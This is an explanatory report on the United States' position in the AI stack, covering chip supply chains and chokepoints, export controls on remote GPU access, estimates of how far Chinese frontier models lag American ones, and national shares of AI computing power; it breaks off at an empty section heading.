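# The US position in the AI stack: American models, cloud and computing power, and their dependence on foreign chipmaking machines and critical minerals

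## What is the AI stack, and what does it mean to depend on another country for part of it?

The AI stack is the chain of things an AI service needs, from minerals and chipmaking machines through chips and data centres to models. No country supplies the whole chain. American companies develop the most capable models and own most of the world's AI chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of those chips. The factories use machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, including lithography systems that only one Dutch company sells. Many of the metals come from Chinese refineries. A country depends on another for part of the stack when it needs something that the other country's government could withhold or attach conditions to.

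Writers divide the stack in different ways. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an August 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, has eight layers: critical raw materials, energy, semiconductors, cloud infrastructure, AI models, connectivity, connected devices and applications. Brookings (2026) adds data as a layer, and treats talent and governance as needs that cut across all of them. The choice of layers affects how strong a country looks. Rhodium Group argues that the usual Washington list of chips, cloud and models makes the United States look stronger than it is, because it leaves out the minerals and device factories where China is strong.

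### One server rack, from mine to model

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, is a rack, or cabinet, of 72 AI processors that work together as one machine. Its supply chain begins with ore, from which refiners separate metals and purify them to the grade that electronics need. Copper carries the rack's current, rare-earth magnets drive motors inside chipmaking tools, and germanium goes into the glass cores of the fibre-optic cables that link racks.

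A wafer maker grows a large silicon crystal and slices it into thin discs called wafers. Chemical companies supply photoresist, a coating that hardens or softens under light. Nvidia designs the processor with specialised software. It has no chip factory, so it sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, which is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others.

Inside the foundry, machines build up the circuit layer by layer. One tool deposits a thin film on the wafer and another coats it with photoresist. A lithography machine then prints the pattern, using light that passes through or bounces off a patterned plate called a photomask. The foundry washes away the soft resist, etches the film underneath, strips off the remaining resist and starts the next layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. The markets for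 less famous tools are often concentrated too. According to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which uses industry data from about 2021, two American firms, Applied Materials and Lam Research, held the entire market for electrochemical coating tools, and two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, held 96% of the market for tools that apply photoresist.

A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory makers build by stacking chips, sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), joins the processor dies and the HBM into one working AI chip. The *AI chip components documentation* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, treats processor wafers, packaging and HBM as separate supplies. A count of finished chips cannot show which of the three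 is limiting production, because two AI chips may need very different amounts of each.

Assemblers then mount the chips on boards, add networking, power supplies and cooling, and fit everything into the rack. Taiwan has a large part in this trade. Tom's Hardware's *US imports from Taiwan now exceed imports from China* reports that the US imported more from Taiwan than from China in late 2025, for the first time in decades, and links the surge in Taiwanese exports to AI servers.

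The finished rack goes to a data centre, which provides electricity, cooling and a network connection. Epoch AI estimates that the whole site needs roughly twice the chips' rated power. A cloud company can then rent out the rack's computing power over the internet. Finally, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic uses thousands of racks to train a model and thousands more to answer users' requests.

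| Step | Leading country or company | Basis and date |
|---|---|---|
| Refined metals | China | Leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials (Rhodium Group, August 2026) |
| Wafer-processing materials | Japan for advanced photomasks; the US and its partners together for photoresist | 53% of photomasks, about 2021 (Lin); photoresist, August 2026 (Rhodium Group) |
| Design software | United States | 96% of the market, about 2021 (Lin) |
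| Lithography | ASML, Netherlands | Sole maker of EUV machines (Lin) |
| Other wafer tools | United States and Japan | US firms: 91% of plasma deposition tools; Japan: 60% of dielectric etching tools, about 2021 (Lin) |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC, Taiwan | World's leading foundry (Lin) |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | About 85% of the market, August 2026 (Rhodium Group) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | Maker of CoWoS, 2026 (Epoch AI) |
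| Server assembly | Taiwan | Inferred from export growth in late 2025, not from a market share (Tom's Hardware) |
| Data centres | United States | 75% of AI computing capacity, April 2025 (Epoch AI's estimate, in Rhodium Group) |
| Cloud service | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, United States | Three largest cloud companies, 2026 (Epoch AI) |
| Models | United States | Lead at the frontier, August 2026 (Rhodium Group) |

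### Location, ownership, use and jurisdiction

AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing power. Researchers therefore express computing power, or compute, in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The unit is based on theoretical peak speed, so it doesn't account for time a chip spends waiting for memory.

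Even with a common unit, "American compute" can mean several things. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Abu Dhabi with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a developer from Hangzhou rents 4,000 of them to train a model. Existing rules would apply to such a case.

All 10,000 count as Emirati by location and American by ownership. The two counts are easy to mix up because their headline results happen to be close. The 75% in the table is a location figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, from April 2026, puts the share of the world's AI compute owned by five American companies at over 70%. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers because they build and run data centres at the largest scale. If one of them owned the Abu Dhabi site, the site would raise the American share by ownership and lower it by location.

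The company that uses chips may not own them. The Hangzhou developer trains its model on 4,000 H100-equivalents that an ownership count does not list under "China", because Epoch AI assigns rented compute to the cloud company. Epoch AI's "China" category refers to Chinese companies and does not imply that the state owns the chips. Leading AI developers commonly rent compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, while owning very little of the hardware.

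*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) sets out two legal principles that bear on which government can give orders. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its soil, which gives the Emirates a claim. Under the nationality principle, a state has jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies abroad, which gives the United States a claim on the operator and China a claim on the developer. These claims overlap, and having one does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between the governments.

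In a dataset of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, Richardson and colleagues found that American operators accounted for 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment value. They call this an initial estimate, and the data have clear limits: they end in the third quarter of 2024, use investment as a proxy for computing capacity, and lack an identifiable operator for 53% of the projects. Still, a government that pays for a data centre at home may depend on an operator that is subject to another government's authority. "Sovereign" cloud products from American firms do not necessarily solve this. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that they often reconfigure a country's dependencies.

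The US also restricts the chips themselves, whoever operates them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, even outside China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's note, dates that requirement to November 2023. So the Hangzhou developer could not buy the chips through an Emirati subsidiary without a licence. Renting them avoided that requirement, and BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to stop remote access from undercutting the limits on physical shipments.

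Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that took effect on November 19. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, and the hypothetical developer rents more than five times that. If the service began before the rule, the American owner has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face limits on future exports. If the owner sold the site to an Emirati firm,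 the operator would no longer be American, but the chips would still be subject to US controls because the rule also covers later transfers and changes of use.

### Chokepoints, and why market share is a poor guide to dependence

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that one or a few suppliers control and that buyers cannot replace quickly. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* gives three criteria: few substitutes, high barriers to entry, and no easy way to innovate around the product. It applies them to ASML, which meets all three.

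Many suppliers with a large market share fail at least one of these tests. By Lin's figures, Japan has 88% of the market for wafer handlers, the devices that move wafers inside a factory. But the technology is fairly simple, and firms in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make it, so they could probably expand if Japanese supply stopped. American firms have 96% of the market for chip design software, but Lin doubts that this gives lasting control over chip design, because software and intellectual property are easier to move and use than a machine. Workarounds can also partly succeed. China's largest foundry, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines, but it reached the 7-nanometre generation of chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. Using DUV to make more advanced chips means throwing away more faulty ones.

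Dependence on a foreign supplier is also more serious the longer it would take to replace that supplier after stocks run out. Suppose a country buys 90% of a cleaning chemical from one foreign firm, but its own plants could start making the chemical within six months and its factories hold enough to cover eight months of the lost supply. A cut-off would be expensive but would not stop production. Now suppose it buys only 40% of a metal abroad, but a new refinery takes five years to build and stocks cover three months of the lost supply. Its factories could then be short of up to two-fifths of their metal for four years and nine months, which makes this much the worse dependence despite the smaller share. Chinese chip designers face this problem with HBM. The United States has banned HBM sales to China, and Rhodium Group expects Huawei and others to need Chinese-made HBM once their limited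 foreign stocks run out.

How soon a cut-off hurts also depends on what the buyer was getting. Chips already in a data centre keep working after new deliveries stop, whereas cloud access can end the same day. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so users who already have a copy can keep using it.

When a government cuts off a foreign customer, it also hurts any domestic company that earns much of its income from that customer, and the customer's government may retaliate. Dylan concludes that a middle power gets real leverage from a chokepoint only if the stronger country cannot easily find a substitute, would lose more than the middle power from a cut-off, and could not force the middle power to back down by escalating. These conditions are hard to meet, and market shares alone don't show whether they are met.

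### Weaponized interdependence

The best-known theory of how states turn such positions into power comes from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*. In their account, newcomers to a network tend to connect to whichever member already has the most connections, which makes that member more attractive to the next newcomer. Businesses looking for efficiency therefore build networks around a few hubs, without considering foreign policy. A government with authority over a hub can later use it to coerce others. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea more broadly, as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

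Farrell and Newman argue that a government can use a hub to watch what passes through it, which they call the "panopticon effect", or to shut someone out, the "chokepoint effect". Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. It linked about 500 firms in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions by 2016, when a bank without it was in serious trouble. The United States and its allies could both read SWIFT's traffic and expel a country's banks, so long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could watch by itself because so much traffic ran through American companies, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting another state off. In their theory, a government therefore needs both jurisdiction over the hub and the laws and agencies to use it.

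Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the political scientists who made interdependence a central idea in their field, had expected global networks to become less lopsided as other hubs appeared. Nye also argued that closely connected states are more hesitant to attack one another. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves, at least in the short to medium term, so the imbalance lasts.

Farrell and Newman's theory fits some layers of the AI stack better than others. A cloud company is close to what they call a hub, because it can see some of what its customers do and can refuse them service. Richardson and colleagues discuss how data centre operators might keep records and enforce rules for governments. A government can learn much less from a metal refinery. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities with many suppliers, and they treat reliance on a single country for a good as a separate,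 older source of power. That older idea may better describe a metal refined mostly in one country, though the buyer faces much the same difficulty.

Both the United States and China now have the kind of legal tools the theory requires. The American foreign direct product rule extends export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software. China has built up export controls on its rare-earth magnets over the past two years, and in October 2025 it announced licence requirements for foreign-made products containing as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths. It then postponed those requirements for a year under a trade truce with the United States.

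## How far ahead are American frontier models?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. American companies make the leading ones, but estimates of how far these are ahead of the best Chinese models range from a couple of weeks to about nine months. One widely quoted report describes the gap as "effectively closed". The estimates were made at different times, but they disagree mostly because researchers are measuring different things.

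### Lags measured in months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, because some tests are much harder than others and nobody runs every model on every test, which would make a plain average misleading. As the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), each model gets a capability score, and each benchmark gets a difficulty (the capability needed to score 50%) and a slope (how sharply results improve with capability). Epoch AI chooses the values that best predict all the observed results. On the resulting scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

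To convert the score gap into time, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on a given day and finds when the best American model last had the same score or a lower one. Scores within one point count as equal. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Every model that set a new high score in that period was American.

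The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), got a similar answer in spring 2026. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI also used item response theory, in a simpler form where a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On its scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times as high.

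The difference was small on some tests and large on others. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model had matched American models that were two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, found the model level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

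CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but independent data support its finding here. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, DeepSeek V4 Pro has 149.2 points, also within a point of GPT-5. CAISI has since reported a somewhat shorter lag for GLM-5.2, a model released in June by Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

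Even on a single index, the measured lead can change by months depending on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones between January and May 2026. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Open models lagged by an average of four months if catching up meant being statistically hard to distinguish from an older closed model, and by six months if it meant scoring higher than one.

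### What a gap of 2.7% means

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* claims that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". It bases this on ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating.

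Arena's ratings resemble the Elo ratings used in chess, where only the difference between two players' ratings has meaning. With a 39-point lead, the leader's expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that forecast unchanged but cut the percentage gap between the ratings to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%. The percentage gap is therefore a poor measure of the lead. The expected share of wins is more informative, and it shows a close contest. In February 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had come even closer, within 5 points of the American leader.

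But an Arena vote records which answer a person prefers. If someone asks for a polite email, two good models may both write one, and the vote won't reflect what else the stronger model can do. Research from 2025 by Singh and colleagues, cited by Stanford HAI, also suggests that developers can improve their Arena standing by adapting models to the platform, without making them more capable in general.

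Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between US and Chinese models at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. A percentage gap is at least meaningful for test scores, which have a true zero, but it shrinks as tests become too easy. A model that scores 95% is only about 3% behind one that scores 98%, yet it makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

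### Kimi K3

The strongest case that Chinese models have nearly caught up is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). In Arena's general text ranking, it finished ahead of Anthropic's flagship until June, Opus 4.8, while costing 40% less.

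Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. scaling01 counted that it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. However, 24 of the 35 tested either vision or work as an agent, and none tested cybersecurity, long documents or advanced mathematics. In Epoch AI's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

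The estimated lag also depends on the index. scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index published by the firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's later data support the longer figure. By September, its index gave Kimi K3 157.3 points, compared with 162.5 for Fable 5 and 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3's score falls between those of two OpenAI models released in early February and early March.

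The gap was wider in cybersecurity. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes gave models a simulated company network to attack in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The institutes had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the results compare ability rather than willingness.

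Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded from Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* reports his argument that the model overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, replies that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The evidence fits thezvi's view better. Kimi K3 led in some kinds of coding, but that is not enough to show general parity when it was months behind in mathematics and hacking.

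| Measurement | Chinese models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | Best available each day, 2023 to about December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Stanford HAI, Arena votes | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, March 2026 | 39 rating points (2.7%) |
| CAISI, nine benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
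| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, preliminary Capabilities Index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

### The position in December 2026

The strongest public models are now Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Epoch AI's September data include none of them, so any figure for the current gap is partly a projection. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. If that pace continued, the top score would be about 169 in early December, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175.

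Kimi K3 was still the highest-scoring Chinese model in the September data. An American model first clearly passed its level on March 5, so the lag would have reached nine months by December 5 if no Chinese developer had released a higher-scoring model since September. Nine months is also the upper end of Ahmed's (2026) estimate, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, of how far Chinese models may fall behind under export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

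These comparisons use release dates, which can hide part of the American lead because the leading American labs have stronger models than the ones they sell. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. Anthropic's employees had access to a model of that name from February 24, though the analyst scaling01 notes that it may have been a different version. Scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score at 161, close to that of Fable 5, which became publicly available in June. American labs also tend to do more thorough safety testing before a release, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the true gap.

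A five-month lag means that the best Chinese model matches an American one from five months ago. China could take longer than five months to reach today's frontier, because the newer American models may be a larger step up. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Zhipu would reach Mythos Preview's level in late December, almost nine months after its announcement, and that Chinese models as a group would do so in March 2027, 11 months after it. Both projections extend recent trends in a straight line, so one unusually good model could make them wrong.

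### Compute and distillation

Chinese developers mostly blame the gap on a shortage of compute. According to Rhodium Group, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters, while Chinese ones had tens of billions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each piece of text, and can be a small fraction of the total. Liang said Chinese developers were "far from being able to train" a model that large. He attributed the gaps in talent and applications to the gap in compute, because a lab with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, so its researchers learn less and the best ones may go elsewhere.

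Estimates of training compute fit this account. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 6 × 10^24 operations to train. Its estimate for GPT-5, released five months earlier, is 11 times as high, though Epoch labels that estimate speculative.

Developers in China have found ways to compensate for having less computing power. Kimi K3 uses a technique called Attention Residuals, which reportedly makes training about 25% more efficient for less than 2% extra compute. Some companies rent chips abroad, and some have smuggled them. Another method is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. Either way, it gets some of the benefit of expensive research without repeating it.

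Companies commonly distill their own models, but American labs generally forbid customers from using model outputs to build competing models. Anthropic has reported several times that it traced large-scale distillation to Chinese labs.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A benchmark score doesn't show whether a developer discovered a method or copied the results of someone else's, so it can't show how good Chinese models would be if American labs stopped the copying. scaling01 proposes testing this indirectly by comparing Chinese models' hacking skills with their ordinary coding skills. American models often refuse to help with hacking, so those skills should be hard to copy, and a model that relied heavily on distillation should be weaker at hacking than at ordinary coding.

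Kimi K3's poor results in cybersecurity fit that prediction, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. The evidence on GLM-5.2 is mixed. scaling01 notes that it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the British institute's simulated networks, although many of its developer's own coding results put it close to Opus 4.8. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking, which should be the hardest area to copy, than it did overall. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, while its overall ability matched that of a model released six months before it. Other explanations for fast catching-up include training aimed at public benchmarks and the advantage of knowing what has already worked.

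### Model counts and downloads

The United States has a clear lead in the number of notable AI models, but the counts vary. The AI Index lists 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, according to crypto.news (2026), whereas Rhodium Group has 45 and 31. Deciding which models are notable takes judgement, and researchers revise their lists as they add models or reconsider which country a developer belongs to. Epoch AI's data, for instance, credited Google DeepMind's models to both the United States and Britain around the end of 2025, but to the United States alone by May 2026. Choices like these probably account for the difference. Neither count is a good measure of who leads at the frontier, because a record-breaking model counts the same as a modest one.

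China leads the US in downloads of open-weight models. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, Chinese models had 41% of all downloads in 2025 and American models had 31%, according to Rhodium Group. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 1.4 billion downloads, compared with 544 million for Meta's. These shares leave out the most capable American models, which nobody can download. They also don't measure use, because a company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, or download it again each time it sets up a server.

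Chinese models appeal to users largely because they cost less and because nobody can withdraw a downloaded model. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, in part by making cheaper Chinese models the default for its engineers. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. For work like this, a model six months behind may be good enough. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argues that being at the frontier matters more in business software, where a more capable model can earn customers more money.

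Countries other than the United States and China are much further behind. Only those two had ten or more notable models in 2025. France's Mistral AI is the leading independent European developer. Its Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, scores 142.5 points in Epoch AI's data, roughly the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. By the method Epoch AI uses for China, Mistral's model was about 13 months behind the American frontier at release. Google DeepMind is based in London and is far more capable, but its owner is American.

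## How much of the world's AI computing power is American?

The United States has a little over 70% of the world's AI computing power, whether counted by where the chips are or by who owns them. Nobody has a comparable national figure for who uses the chips, but the five AI developers with the most compute, all American or American-owned, probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. China has between 5% and 10%, not counting the chips its companies rent abroad.

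| Measure | United States | China | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 72% | About 10% | Shipped from 2022 to 2026 | Customs records and production data |
| Location, older count | 75% | 15% | Spring 2025 | Known clusters, covering 10–20% of the world total |
| Ownership | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | Just over 5% (without smuggled chips) | End of 2025 | Chip sales, divided among buyers |
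| Use | Under half (five leading developers only) | No comparable figure | End of 2025 | Power capacity, spending and chip ownership |

### Location

The 72% comes from an October 2026 estimate, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, that covers all the AI compute shipped since 2022. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study, explains that customs records are so useful because companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so a chip bound for a data centre anywhere else has to cross a border. Chips that China makes for itself don't appear in these records, so Epoch AI adds them from production data.

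China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, according to 何. The average chip in China is therefore a little over half as powerful as the world average.

The American share is also rising. In the first half of 2026, the United States received 78% of new AI compute, compared with its 72% share of the total. New deliveries affect the total quickly because sales are growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's chips provide about 60% of all the computing power sold so far (1 − 1/2.5). If the United States took 78% of new compute for another full year, its overall share would rise to about 76%.

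The older count instead added up the computing power of the large AI clusters that researchers could identify in each country. It put 75% in the United States and 15% in China, but the list covered only 10 to 20% of the world total. If the list covered 15%, the researchers had located about 11% of the world's AI computing power in the United States and had no location for the 85% outside the list. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used similar data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. China's share of the world total could still be lower than 15%, since the list also missed many clusters in other countries.

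The customs-based estimate is the better guide because it doesn't depend on researchers finding each data centre. But customs records show only where shipments were declared, so the estimate may still count a server in Malaysia after it has been smuggled on to China.

### Ownership

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips each designer has sold, using company earnings, analysts' estimates and media reports. Its *AI Chip Owners* then divides those chips among buyers to estimate who owns them. Nvidia doesn't publish a full list of who bought what, so Epoch AI runs a simulation that repeatedly draws plausible values for Nvidia's total sales and each customer's share, and reports the middle result.

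By this method, the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of the world total, or around 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI attributes almost 4 million of those to chips Google designed itself. Meta has roughly 10% of the world total.

The full American share is higher than 71%, because other American companies own chips too. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents in its two Memphis data centres at the end of 2025, which adds almost 3 percentage points. Cloud companies such as CoreWeave add more. Epoch AI assigns a significant minority of the world's chips to unnamed "other" owners, so it can't give an exact national total.

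Epoch AI also uses "ownership" loosely. Outside investors may own part of a data centre that it assigns to a technology company, or the company may have pledged its chips as security for a loan. Some of the chips in the count were not yet running, because chip designers usually record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler.

### Use

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and it has also signed with Google and Amazon. Anthropic relies mainly on Amazon and Google. Anthropic's largest known site at the end of 2025 was an Amazon campus in Indiana, where Trainium2 chips provided about as much computing power as 500,000 Nvidia H100s.

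These contracts are often between competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's Gemini. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of the larger Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing power in 2025.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI calculated that this could run Nvidia chips equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. Dividing OpenAI's reported $16 billion spending on cloud compute in 2025 by plausible rental prices gives a similar answer.

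OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power can only be given as a range because nobody knows how many chips were running. Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and OpenAI had 11% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and OpenAI had 14%. Neither figure includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add a quarter to OpenAI's total.

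Anthropic probably had at least 1 million H100-equivalents and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together with OpenAI, they used roughly 20 to 30% of the world's working compute. Epoch AI adds about 15% for the AI labs inside Google and Meta, which brings the five labs' share to somewhat less than half. The 15% is the least certain part of the estimate because it assumes each lab gets around half of its parent company's chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta needs a lot of compute to choose the posts and ads people see.

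The world's remaining compute goes to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and AI for other purposes such as biology and robotics. The leading labs' share is growing. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and theirs kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have 40% in two and a half years.

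### China's share

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers. This figure leaves out smuggled chips, which explain much of the difference from the 10% estimate based on where chips are located. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by then through legal imports and its own production. Adding the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 gives nearly 1.9 million, or about 9% of the world total.

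China's own production is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia, whose average chip is nearly seven times as powerful. Huawei would therefore produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Shipments of Google's chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei is expected to make all year.

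About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. This helps with large models but doesn't increase the total compute Huawei can produce.

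#### Horinger and Colossus 2

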